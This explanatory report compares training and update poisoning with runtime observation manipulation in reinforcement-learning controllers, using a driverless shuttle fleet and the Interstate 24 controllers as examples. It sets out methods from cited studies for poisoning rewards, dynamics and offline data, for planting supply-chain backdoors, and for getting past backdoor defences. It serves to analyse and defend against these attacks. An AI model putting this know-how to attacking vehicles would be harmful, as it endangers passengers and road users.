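# Training and Update Poisoning versus Runtime Observation Manipulation in Reinforcement-Learning Systems

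## What are the two threats, and what does each one change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that actions with good scores become more likely. Engineers use it to train controllers that must make long series of connected decisions, such as those in vehicles, robots and traffic systems. An attacker can try to make such a controller behave dangerously in two broad ways. The first is to change what the controller has learned, by tampering with its training or with the files used to install the trained controller on the machine. The second is to leave the controller as its makers approved it and feed it false information about its surroundings while it runs.

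Controllers of this kind already run on public roads. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sets speed limits on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Its 67 learned controllers made about 35 million decisions in the six months after March 2024. In November 2022, researchers put learned controllers into 100 vehicles on the same highway to smooth the traffic. This was the largest field test of its type, according to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024).

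### The parts of a learned controller

Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of 86 studies, set out the standard vocabulary. The state is the true condition of the world at one moment: where the vehicles are, how fast they move, what colour the traffic light shows. The observation is what the controller receives about that state, and the two can differ, if only because sensors have limits. The controller responds with an action, such as braking, and the world moves to a new state. During training each action also earns a reward, a number that rises when things go well. The policy is the learned function that turns observations into actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards discounted:

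R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.999, a reward fifty decisions from now still counts for about 95% of its value, so a policy can learn to give up a little comfort now to avoid trouble later.

Suppose a town runs a fleet of driverless shuttles. A learned policy sets each shuttle's speed, and a supplier sends the fleet a new version every month. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar, real speed controller trained for cars on Interstate 24. Its observation includes the car's own speed now and over the last half second, the speed of the vehicle in front, the gap between the two, and target speeds for the road ahead, which come from a commercial traffic feed. Software rescales these values to lie between −1 and 1. The action is an acceleration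 between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. The reward subtracts penalties for fuel use, harsh acceleration, a gap outside the permitted range and following too far behind.

The policy itself is a neural network with four hidden layers of 64 units, which works out at roughly 13,000 adjustable numbers, its weights. The usual symbol for all the weights together is θ, and one line then describes the whole arrangement:

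a = π_θ(o)

The policy π, with weights θ, takes an observation o and outputs an action a. Nobody can judge whether a vehicle will brake in time by reading 13,000 weights, so it matters a great deal where the weights came from and whether anyone has altered them since.

### Two paths to the brakes

Whether the shuttle stops in time behind a van depends on two chains of events. The slower one takes about a month. Engineers build a simulator, fill it with recorded driving data, write a reward function and run the training procedure. They package the resulting weights with the scaling values, configuration and code that the policy needs, and the supplier sends the package to the fleet. A policy-update artifact is any file that changes a deployed policy's behaviour, whether it holds weights or settings. Small inputs to training can matter a lot. Lichtlé and colleagues trained on four recorded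 highway trajectories, chosen for their stop-and-go waves, in a run of about six hours on 90 processors. An error in one of those recordings, or in one of the reward's four penalty coefficients, would have directly affected what the policy learned.

The fast chain repeats while the shuttle drives. Radar, cameras and other sensors measure the surroundings. Perception software turns the measurements into a state estimate, such as a van 12 metres ahead and its speed. The policy maps that estimate to an acceleration, and the control system works the brakes. Demontis and colleagues call these stages perception, planning and control. They add that some newer designs instead train one network to turn raw sensor data into driving commands, so a disturbed image corrupts perception and planning together.

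Training poisoning attacks the slow chain by corrupting the rewards, data, environment or code that produce the policy. Artifact tampering attacks the same chain after training has finished, by changing or replacing a policy-update artifact. In both cases, the shuttle receives a correct observation but runs the wrong policy, computing π_θ′(o). Observation manipulation attacks the fast chain by falsifying what the policy observes. The approved weights and software stay unchanged, so the shuttle computes π_θ(o′).

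"Function" has to cover more than the weights θ here. Suppose an attacker leaves the weights alone but edits the scaling values, so that a gap of 12 metres reaches the network as the number that used to represent 40 metres. The radar reading is correct and the weights match the approved ones, but the shuttle still drives too close. This is artifact tampering because the attacker changed a file rather than a measurement.

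Poisoning also differs from the other attacks in how it causes bad behaviour. Training picks θ to maximise expected return, so an attacker who alters the reward or the simulator changes the problem being solved. Training then finds a good solution to the altered problem, and the resulting policy may not look broken. Demontis and colleagues give the example of rewards that consistently favour the wrong side of the road. The policy learns to drive there and may do so smoothly. Under observation manipulation, the policy remains a good solution to the intended problem and goes wrong only because its input doesn't match the situation on the road.

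In the Interstate 24 controller, one false gap reading can mislead both the policy and its failsafe, because both use the same value. Lichtlé and colleagues designed the failsafe to override the policy and brake as hard as the system allows whenever the estimated time to collision drops to six seconds or less. To be cautious, it slightly inflates the car's own speed when calculating how fast the gap is closing. With both vehicles at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a closing speed of about 2.3 metres per second, so the failsafe brakes at any gap up to 14 metres. If the true gap is 12 metres but the reading is 20, the estimated time to collision is 8.6 seconds and the failsafe doesn't brake when it should.

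A poisoned policy would do worse against this particular rule. Given a true reading of 12 metres, the override brakes whatever acceleration the policy asks for. (That holds only if the attacker has not also altered the failsafe, which may well travel in the same monthly package.)

### How the literature sorts the attacks

The literature mainly distinguishes attacks by when they happen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker might control part of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. Once the model is in use, an attacker can change its outputs by altering its inputs, which the taxonomy calls evasion. NIST presents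 the taxonomy as covering reinforcement learning, though most of its examples come from image, text or malware classifiers.

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, five of which carry over fairly easily to the shuttle. Control of training data lets an attacker insert or modify recorded drives. Model control gives access to the weights, and source code control extends to the learning algorithm and the third-party libraries it depends on. Control of "testing data", a name that makes more sense for classifiers, lets an attacker alter what the finished policy observes. Query access lets an attacker submit inputs and see the outputs, which helps in copying a policy or searching for inputs that mislead it. The sixth item, "label limit", is a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels on the training samples. It fits reinforcement learning poorly, since reinforcement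 learning uses a reward signal instead of labels.

Artifact tampering does not fit neatly into this scheme either. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack during the training stage, but their category of model poisoning includes direct changes to a model after training and malicious code that a supplier adds to it. The timing matters to the shuttle operator because a clean training run does not stop someone from swapping a file on its way to the vehicle.

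Backdoor attacks involve both threats. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a policy and that appears only when the policy's observations contain a particular pattern, called a trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

Researchers first published attacks of both kinds on reinforcement learning in 2017, adapting methods that others had devised for classifiers such as spam filters. Demontis and colleagues sort what has followed by the access an attacker has and the harm that results:

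- An attacker who can reach only the trained policy can violate its integrity, either by driving its return down (a crash into a guardrail, say) or by steering the vehicle into a chosen state such as a dead end. By watching the policy act, the attacker can also copy it, which counts as a breach of privacy.
- An attacker who can reach training can violate availability, so that the policy never learns its task or learns a different one altogether. The attacker can also aim at integrity, with a policy that misbehaves only in certain states, such as roundabouts, or only when a trigger appears.

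The integrity attacks on training are hard to notice, because the policy drives normally the rest of the time.

The survey also records whether an attacker changes the environment, the state, the observation, the action or the reward. Observation manipulation can work through more than one of these. A false radar return alters the observation directly, whereas a sticker or painted pattern alters the environment, which a working camera then captures. The painted pattern requires no access to the vehicle. Interfering with the action on its way to the brakes belongs to neither threat, since the policy and the observation both stay correct.

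Poisoning has received less attention in research on driving, accounting for only three of the fourteen entries in the survey's table of attacks on driving tasks. Demontis and colleagues also note that the driving studies ran largely in simulators and that nobody has tested a defence on a real vehicle. Their taxonomy is therefore useful for identifying what an attacker could attempt, but it is poor evidence of how often attacks would succeed on a road.

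### The threats side by side

| | Training poisoning | Artifact tampering | Observation manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights θ, through the process that produces them | θ, or the code, configuration or scaling values around it | The observation o |
| Access needed | Training data, reward function, simulator or training code | Packaging system, update server or storage in the vehicle | Sensors, data links or simply the roadside |
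| Time of attack | Before or during training | After training, before or after installation | While the vehicle operates |
| Vehicles reached | Usually all that install the update | All that receive the package, or one if the attacker alters it locally | Usually those near the source of the false signal |
| Persistence | Until retraining or a return to a clean version | Until someone replaces the file | Usually ends with the false signal |
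| Evidence left | Corrupt data or code, if the supplier kept them | A file that differs from the approved one | Perhaps odd values in sensor logs; the policy files match the approved ones |

The evidence each attack leaves largely explains why the controls differ. A signature cryptographically proves who approved a file and that it has not changed since. It exposes a swapped package, but a supplier who unknowingly trained on corrupt data will still sign the poisoned policy. Provenance covers earlier steps because it is a verifiable record of the data, code and process that produced an artifact. Ordinary testing also helps with some poisoning. Attacks that degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in its standard performance figures, as Vassilev and colleagues note, but selective attacks may not.

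None of this applies to o, where the nearest equivalent is a robustness certificate, a proof that a policy's action or return stays within bounds for every attack up to a stated size. That size is typically the maximum distance between o′ and o, and a gap reading of 20 metres instead of 12 could easily exceed it.

Poisoning usually reaches a whole fleet and observation manipulation only a few vehicles, but there are exceptions. A spoofed satellite-navigation signal can mislead every shuttle in range that relies on it. The Interstate 24 controller's target speeds depend on a single broadcast traffic feed that updates about once a minute, so one false entry could reach every car on the affected stretch and last until a later update corrected it. It is unclear how much harm this would do. Lichtlé and colleagues found that their controller coped in simulation without the downstream information,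 but false information could have a different effect from missing information. Conversely, someone with a few minutes inside a depot might poison a single shuttle by replacing its files.

The effects also vary in how long they last. In that controller, the gap value doesn't depend on earlier readings, so it is right again at the next observation after a correct reading returns, though the car may by then be too close to stop. A painted pattern can mislead every shuttle that passes until someone removes it. If the supplier trains next month's policy on this month's driving logs, a false observation from one drive can also affect the new policy.

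## How can an attacker corrupt what a policy learns?

The simplest case of poisoning has one state and two possible actions. The shuttle is closing on a stopped van, where braking earns a reward of 1 and coasting earns 0.6. The training software estimates what each action is worth by averaging the rewards in its samples, so with honest data it learns to brake. Now suppose an attacker raises the reward by 2 in a share p of the coasting samples. Coasting then appears to earn an average of

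0.6 + 2p

which exceeds 1 once p passes 20%. From then on the policy coasts towards the van every time, without any trigger.

The 20% is a share of the coasting samples alone. If only a tenth of all samples show coasting, the attacker has to alter just over 2% of the total. If the attacker adds B to each altered reward, the share of coasting samples altered must exceed 0.4/B, so a larger B requires fewer altered samples. But a coasting reward of 2.6 is easy to spot when unaltered rewards never exceed 1. An attacker who stays within that limit can at best make coasting look as good as braking by raising coasting rewards, and so has to lower the braking rewards instead. Cutting them from 1 to 0 in more than 40% of the braking samples would be enough.

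### How one false value reaches other states

To weigh later rewards against immediate ones, many training methods estimate a value Q for every action a in every state s:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the last term is the discounted value of the best action in s′. Each estimate depends on the estimates for later states, so errors spread to the estimates for earlier states.

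Suppose the shuttle, one decision before it reaches the van, can either slow down early or keep its speed. Slowing early earns 0.8 and leads to a clear road worth 1. Keeping speed earns 0.5 and leads to the spot behind the van, which is also worth 1 as long as the shuttle brakes there. Ignoring the discount, slowing early is worth 1.8 and keeping speed is worth 1.5. If an attacker has poisoned half of the coasting samples behind the van, coasting there looks worth 1.6, so keeping speed looks worth 2.1. The policy then wrongly learns to keep speed at the earlier decision too, even though the attacker changed no samples from that state.

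The same spreading can work against a careless attacker. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) gives an example in which the attacker lures the learner into an action with a lower immediate reward, but that action leads to a state with a much higher reward. In the paper's experiments, random poisoning sometimes helped the learner.

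Sun and colleagues also distinguish two aims. An attacker may want the learner to end up with a bad policy, and so try to minimise that policy's expected return. Or the attacker may have a target policy, usually written π†, and try to minimise the distance between π† and the learned policy. Sun and colleagues argue that the first aim is usually harder for an attacker who doesn't know the environment, because the attacker must work out what the worst behaviour is before teaching it.

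### False rewards

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, wrote down the attacker's problem for a chosen policy. Their attacker knows the whole environment, meaning every reward and every probability of moving from one state to another, but not the learner's algorithm. The attacker replaces the true rewards R with false ones R̂:

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ(π†, R̂) ≥ ρ(π, R̂) + ε for every other policy π

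The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the target policy's average reward, ρ, exceed that of every other policy by a margin ε. With 100 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 other policies, too many to check. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the 100 policies that differ from the target in a single state. They also proved that a solution exists for any target policy if the size of the changes is unlimited.

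An attacker can steer a learner that gathers its own experience toward a target policy by lowering rewards only for actions that policy would not take. As the learner settles on the target policy, it tries those actions less often, so the attacker has less to alter. Rakhsha and colleagues tested their attacks on four states in a row, where the learner could move left or right and the target policy always moved right. The reward attack could make that policy best by every margin they tried, from 0 to 1, though larger margins required more change to the rewards.

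Sun and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the environment. Their attacker intercepts each batch of experience before the learner trains on it, and can alter the recorded states, actions or rewards. The problem then has two levels, because the attacker must predict how the learner will respond:

minimise the sum of L(πₖ₊₁) over all batches k, where πₖ₊₁ = f(πₖ, poisoned batch k)

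The function f is the learning algorithm, and L is either the policy's return or its distance from π†. The attacker can poison only a set number of batches and change each by only a set amount. The attacker cannot solve this problem exactly because later batches do not exist yet. Sun and colleagues instead estimate how far a small change to the current batch would move the policy, and poison the batches where it would move furthest. They tested this on four learning algorithms and five simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each. Choosing batches this way lowered returns more than choosing them at random in almost all cases. In two of the tasks, they also taught learners to move right nearly all the time. Their attacker still has to know which algorithm the learner uses.

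Two years later, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement as well. Their attacker sees each state, action and reward as training proceeds and can add a false amount Δ to the reward, but knows neither the algorithm nor how the environment works. The aim is sabotage:

minimise V(π₀) subject to at most C altered steps and |Δ| ≤ B at each

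where V(π₀) is the true return of the best policy found during training. One of their two methods picks a policy at random and penalises the learner whenever it acts as that policy would. In most tasks, a learner that must avoid an arbitrary action in every state will sooner or later have to avoid one it needs.

The clearest result comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained with the standard algorithm TD3. Without an attack, the learner reached a return of about 3,500. When Xu and colleagues altered 1% of the 600,000 training steps, the return was 3,482 if they altered the steps at random and 159 if they used their own method. Other combinations of algorithm and task were more resistant. On the same robot, the SAC algorithm still reached 2,220 with 1% of steps altered, though it fell to 55 at 2%. In the LunarLander task, one learner largely withstood the attacks.

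Although the 1% figure is low, the individual changes were large. The attack shifted each altered reward in Hopper by 25, while the average reward per step ranges over only about 4, so a simple range check might catch the changes. Xu and colleagues also compared their method with that of Sun and colleagues on one task, using Sun and colleagues' budget rules. The average return during training fell from 30.1 to 14.8 with Xu and colleagues' method and to 25.5 with Sun and colleagues' method.

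The proof that a reward attack can teach any policy relies on a table with a separate reward for every action in every state. Deep learners generalise instead of keeping such a table, so a false reward for one action also shifts the estimates for similar actions. For example, if a learner models reward as a straight-line function of braking force, no set of false rewards can make it estimate a higher reward for moderate braking than for both coasting and full braking, because a straight line is always highest at one end.

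*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an exact test for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in some set of features. The attacker leaves the rewards for the target policy's own actions unchanged, keeps the false reward function within a size limit, and looks for the largest margin ε by which the target action can beat every alternative in every state the target policy visits. If the largest ε is positive, the attack succeeds with total tampering that becomes negligible relative to the length of training. Otherwise, even a standard learner with no special defences resists the attack unless the attacker keeps tampering throughout.

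Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on learned linear models of three simulated tasks, using conspicuous target policies such as making a robot run backwards or a car climb the wrong hill. In settings the test marked as vulnerable, the learner adopted the target policy 97% to 100% of the time. In settings marked as robust, the attack failed in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on the task and the measure of failure. They caution that the result may not hold for the original, non-linear tasks. Even so, it corrects the impression from 2020 that a patient attacker can teach a learner any policy.

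### Altered dynamics and simulators

An attacker can change what happens after each action without changing the reward function. For example, an attacker could alter a simulator so that a following car nearly always hits the shuttle when the shuttle brakes. The reward function correctly penalises collisions and the learner correctly maximises the reward, so the resulting policy avoids braking.

Rakhsha and colleagues posed this as the same kind of problem, with transition probabilities P in place of rewards:

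minimise ‖P̂ − P‖ subject to ρ(π†, P̂) ≥ ρ(π, P̂) + ε for every other policy π

The attacker must also leave some probability on every transition that was possible before. One solution is to find the state with the lowest expected return under the target policy, then make every alternative action the agent might prefer lead there more often.

Falsifying transitions is harder than falsifying rewards. Changing one transition changes how often the learner visits every other state, so the effects of each edit depend on all the others. In a 100-state version of the test, computing the attack took about 157 seconds, compared with less than one second for rewards. The attack may also be impossible, because if all states earn nearly the same reward, changing the transitions between them can't make one policy much better than another. In the four-state test, no attack on transitions worked at margins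 above 0.85.

It is unclear how far this carries over to a driving simulator. Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker edit each transition probability separately, whereas a simulator has settings, such as tyre grip or sensor delay, that each alter many transitions at once. An attacker who changes the tyre grip could easily produce a policy that brakes too late on a wet road, but would have much less control over what else the policy learns.

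Swapping actions during training has a similar effect. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists this as action poisoning, in which the attacker changes the learner's action before the environment receives it. If the learner selects hard braking but the simulator applies light braking, the data will show that hard braking barely slows the vehicle.

Some newer controllers carry their own copy of the dynamics in the form of a world model, a network that predicts the next state and lets the controller try out plans before acting. Developers may update such a model from logs that deployed machines send back. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attack those updates by changing the recorded next state in a small share of the log entries, while leaving the recorded state, action and reward as they were. The attacker could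 get in through the logging path, the service that collects the logs, or an insider. Their problem is

minimise J(P, π_ψ) + λ L(ψ, P)

where ψ is the world model after the update, π_ψ is the behaviour that planning with it produces, J is the true return of that behaviour and L is the model's prediction error. The number λ sets how much the attacker gives up in damage to keep the error small and avoid detection. A small error can still do harm, since the controller feeds each prediction into the next and the errors build up over the length of the plan. Hu and colleagues report large drops in performance across simulated robot tasks. Their main experiments give the attacker the model's design and starting weights, which they present as a worst case.

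### Corrupted offline datasets

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely from recorded experience. This suits driving, where trial and error is dangerous, but the learner never gathers new experience that could contradict a false record. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a defence with provable limits on the damage. The paper distinguishes corruption during collection, which can affect whole recorded drives, from later edits to single entries.

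For sabotage, the attacker's problem is to choose a poisoned dataset D′ that minimises the true return of the policy trained on it:

minimise J(π(D′)) subject to at most a share q of entries altered, each by at most a fraction η

False rewards work here much as they do in the one-state example. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites the rewards in a dataset so that, for example, good driving gets low rewards and poor driving gets high ones.

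*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that targets rare behaviour without changing the rewards. Driving logs, for example, contain a lot of straight-line driving and relatively few sharp turns. The attacker, a malicious supplier or processor of data, finds the rarest short sequences and slightly alters the recorded states and actions until they resemble common ones. The learner then has almost no data from which to learn the rare manoeuvres.

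The attack altered 1% of the data, with η set at 5%. Returns fell by 83% on average across four learning algorithms, tested on three simulated robots and the CARLA driving simulator, and by 90% when the attacker used a network trained on the clean data to select the sequences. In CARLA alone, the falls were 68% and 85%, respectively. An attacker who could see only a randomly chosen 1% of the data still cut one robot's return by 70%. An anomaly detector did no better on the poisoned entries than on clean ones.

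The 5% limit still allows large relative changes to small entries because it is measured against the largest number in each recorded state or action. If that number is 20, the attacker may shift any other entry by almost 1, which could double a small entry or reduce it to zero.

To explain the damage, Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in the learner's value estimates. Over l steps, this bound grows with K^l, where K is the largest ratio between how often the policy would take an action in some state and how often the data show it. If poor coverage makes K = 2, the factor is 32 over five steps, though the actual error may be smaller. The bound can't fully explain the damage, because an algorithm that only copies the recorded actions, without estimating any values, lost about as much as the others.

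An attacker can also find influential entries by their temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value the learner predicted and the value implied by the recorded reward and next state. Entries with large errors change the weights most during training. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025), a technical report, altered each entry in proportion to this error. On a simulated walking robot, the return of one common algorithm fell from 3,718 to 681, while random noise in the same setting left it at 3,152. Another algorithm, IQL, never lost more than a third of its return, although it started from a much lower score.

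### How realistic is the access?

Papers since 2020 generally assume that attackers have less access than earlier work did, but there are exceptions. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), on wireless network control, still assumes that the attacker knows both the environment and the learning algorithm. The attacker reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the learner is doing well.

Even Xu and colleagues' undemanding attack requires a live connection to the training run. If a supplier trains shuttle policies in a simulator on its own servers, that connection would probably have to come through an intruder, an insider or a compromised software library. Anyone with that much access could rewrite the reward function and would have little reason to limit the number of steps they alter. The reward channel is more exposed when the rewards come from outside, for example if the supplier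 trains on passengers' comfort ratings.

Access to data is easier to get. Suppliers may buy recordings, download public ones or collect them from vehicles they don't control, and the attacker in Zhou and colleagues' work needs only to be one of the contributors. A single contributor can have more influence when the dataset is small. The Interstate 24 speed controller learned from four recorded trajectories, so anyone who supplied one would have supplied a quarter of the recordings.

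A policy that has lost 83% of its return would fail a basic trial in a clean simulator, so the attacks with the largest reported effects in this literature are probably not the most worrying. None of these experiments tested whether an attacker could teach a subtler fault, such as following slightly too closely in the rain, and it is still unknown whether small changes to a realistic driving dataset could do it.

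## How can a policy be altered after training?

A fault such as following slightly too closely may be hard to teach through poisoned data but can be easy to introduce after training. The attacker may need to change only one number, which doesn't have to be a weight.

### What an update contains

The shuttle supplier's monthly package holds scaling values, code and configuration as well as weights. Preprocessing code assembles the observation from the sensor readings, in the right order and units. Configuration files set action limits and thresholds such as the six-second rule in the Interstate 24 controller's failsafe.

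In the earlier example of artifact tampering, edited scaling values made a gap of 12 metres look like 40. Changing one number is enough to do this. Suppose the approved values map gaps between 0 and 100 metres onto the range −1 to 1:

x = 2 × gap / 100 − 1

When gaps of 0 to 100 metres are scaled to values from −1 to 1, a gap of 12 metres becomes −0.76 and a gap of 40 metres becomes −0.2. If an attacker changes the 100 to 30, a gap of 12 metres becomes −0.2, the value that normally represents 40 metres. Every other gap is exaggerated by the same factor, so 6 metres is scaled to the value for 20.

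To a passenger, this would look the same as a falsified radar signal. An investigator could use the logs to tell them apart, because a spoofed radar records the wrong gap, whereas here the error arises after the radar reading, inside the shuttle's own software. Comparing the scaling file with the approved copy would reveal the problem, but comparing the radar with a camera would not, since both sensors are correct.

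Changing 100 to 30 would probably make the shuttle fail a simple braking test. Changing 100 to 90 makes each gap look 11% larger, so the shuttle might only follow a little too closely.

Thresholds are equally sensitive. The failsafe in the earlier example braked at any gap up to 14 metres, but with a threshold of two seconds instead of six, it would wait until the gap was under 5 metres. If an attacker cut the maximum braking from 3 to 1 metre per second squared, a shuttle travelling at 10 metres per second would need 50 metres to stop instead of about 17.

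### Backdoors from the supply chain

Research on altering finished policies has focused on the weights. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages a policy goes through before it reaches its users. Developers start with a source, usually code or a trained policy from a public repository such as Hugging Face, and add components such as software libraries, configuration files and wrappers (code that connects the policy to its environment). They then train or fine-tune the policy, package its weights and metadata into a compressed file, and deploy that file.

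Vyas and colleagues argue that an attacker can compromise a policy at the sourcing, component or packaging stage without access to the training run. Developers rarely edit borrowed code, because even small changes can ruin a policy's performance, so a malicious change may go unnoticed. The paper presents two attacks, both of which plant a backdoor.

InfrectroRL changes a small set of weights in a trained policy so that one path through the network stays inactive on ordinary observations and forces a chosen action when the trigger appears. The attacker needs the policy's weights and network design, and a way to get the altered copy to users, perhaps by uploading it to a repository under a similar name. The attack requires no training data and takes minutes on a graphics processor.

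TrojanentRL targets the rollout buffer, the component that holds the learner's recent experience until the next weight update. The attacker replaces the buffer in a public library, and developers install it with the rest of the library. The altered buffer changes the rewards attached to observations that contain the trigger, so training favours the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. The attack altered at most 0.025% of the 80 million training steps, or about 20,000.

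Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games over 150 episodes, with a small patch of pixels as the trigger. The table gives their results, rounded to whole percentages. "Score kept" compares the backdoored policy with a clean one when no trigger is present, "score lost" is the drop when the trigger appears, and "action" is how often the policy then takes the attacker's chosen action.

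| Game | InfrectroRL: score kept | Score lost | Action | TrojanentRL: score kept | Score lost | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 41% | 30% |
| Qbert | 85% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 71% | 31% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 73% | 100% | 98% | 78% | 23% |
| Seaquest | 87% | 98% | 100% | 76% | 99% | 97% |
| Beam Rider | 94% | 76% | 100% | 91% | 92% | 100% |

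InfrectroRL gave the attacker almost complete control over the policy's actions in all six games, while TrojanentRL did so in only three. In Space Invaders, TrojanentRL made the policy take the attacker's chosen action only 23% of the time, but the score still fell by 78%. Each attack was noticeable in at least one game. In Seaquest, the altered policies lost 13% to 24% of their normal score, which a supplier might well notice when comparing scores with the previous release.

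Vyas and colleagues also derived a limit on how much InfrectroRL can change a policy's return J when the trigger is absent:

|J(original) − J(altered)| ≤ 2r_max [γδ/(1 − γ)² + B/(σ(1 − γ))]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, B measures the strength of the connections that the edit disables, σ measures how random the policy's actions are, and δ measures how differently the environment behaves under the two policies. The smaller B is, the harder the edit is to detect from ordinary performance. But the limit is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and r_max, no policy can earn more than 100r_max, while the term containing B is 200r_max × B/σ, so the formula rules nothing out once B exceeds half of σ. The proof also covers only a network with one hidden layer, so the measured scores are better evidence of stealth.

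InfrectroRL also got past two published defences, SHINE and BIRD, which look for a likely trigger in the observations and then retrain the policy to ignore it. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, SHINE restored a policy with an older training-time backdoor to an average of 20.9, but the policy altered by InfrectroRL still averaged −20.4. In Breakout, the averages after SHINE were 330 for the training-time backdoor and 5 for InfrectroRL. BIRD had partial success in Space Invaders, where the altered policy averaged 264, compared with about 600 for a clean one. Vyas and colleagues ran these tests on only three games.

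InfrectroRL may need more access than it first appears to. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports that the basic method worked less well in some games, including Breakout. To hide the backdoor in those games, the attacker also disables the altered weights whenever the trigger is absent. A fixed weights file can't do this by itself, so the extra step seems to require altered code or access to the running system.

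### Why retraining may not help

TrojanentRL takes effect during training and is a form of training poisoning because it corrupts the code used to train the policy. But the attacker needs no access to the training run, the data or the reward function. Vyas and colleagues therefore date an infection from the earliest compromised stage, which here is when the developer adds the library to the build, before training carries the flaw into the policy's weights.

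If the shuttle supplier discovers a backdoored policy, deletes it and trains a new one from scratch with the same library, the library will insert the backdoor again. Changing the network design won't prevent this, and an audit of the driving data will find nothing wrong. The supplier has to find and replace the library.

Vyas and colleagues argue that TrojanentRL defeats every defence based on retraining or fine-tuning, but Vyas confirms in his thesis that he did not test the attack against existing defences. Their argument also assumes that the defender retrains with the infected code. A defender who happened to use a clean copy of the library would not reinstall the backdoor, although the original developer's next policy would still contain it.

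Attackers have already used this route against ordinary software. Vyas describes how, in December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as an internal part of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Developers who installed PyTorch's nightly test versions received this package, which stole files such as login keys. In the XZ Utils case, discovered in March 2024, a contributor spent a long time earning the trust of an open-source project's maintainers before hiding a backdoor in its build process. These attacks did not target learned policies, but they show that developers can install compromised components through their normal routines.

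### Altering a policy with a little data

Some newer policies predict the next action from a desired return and the sequence of recent observations and actions, much as a language model predicts the next word. They learn by copying recorded actions, so false rewards, the usual way to plant a backdoor, have little effect on them.

*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attacks such policies after training instead. The attacker can change the weights and has a few recorded trajectories, equal to 0.3% of the dataset, but not the original training data. The attacker briefly retrains the policy to link a trigger with a chosen action while preserving its normal behaviour. This could happen when an outsider uploads an altered policy to a public repository or an employee misuses legitimate access to the weights.

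Across six simulated tasks and three types of sequence model, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on average, and the policies kept 91% of their normal return. An earlier method that poisoned 10% of the training data succeeded 37% of the time. Success rates varied widely, from 100% with a simulated running robot to 30% in a maze task with the same type of model. In a kitchen task, one altered policy lost more than half of its normal return.

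Success here means that the policy produced the chosen action at a single moment in each episode. One bad decision may have little effect on a shuttle that makes several every second, but in a further test Dai and colleagues made the policy hold the action for up to 15 steps after one appearance of the trigger, with little loss of reliability. A shuttle moving at 10 metres per second and making ten decisions per second would travel 15 metres in 15 steps.

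A backdoor's success also depends on the action it is meant to trigger. In preliminary tests on three simulated robots, backdoors that pushed every part of the action to its upper limit worked at least 99% of the time, while those aiming for the middle of the range worked between 11% and 78% of the time. If the same holds for vehicles, full acceleration would be easier to plant than a mild error. That would be more dangerous for passengers, but it might make backdoors easier to test for.

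Dai and colleagues tried five defences, and only fine-tuning on clean data worked well. On one task, fine-tuning on ten clean trajectories cut the attack's success rate to near zero. This defence would fail if the fine-tuning software contained an infected component like TrojanentRL's.

### Attacks on delivery

An attacker can also leave the files unchanged but control which ones reach a vehicle. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) analysed this problem for cars, which contain many small computers that each need their own software. The attacker in this analysis can intercept messages inside or outside the vehicle and has copies of earlier updates, which anyone might collect by posing as a vehicle and requesting them.

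The most serious attack replaces the vehicle's software with the attacker's own. If the vehicle checks signatures properly, the attacker needs stolen signing keys, and a well-designed system requires several. But some of a car's simpler computers leave most of the checking to a main computer. In the baseline design that Kuppusamy and colleagues examined, an attacker who controlled the main computer needed only one set of keys to install malicious software on the simpler ones.

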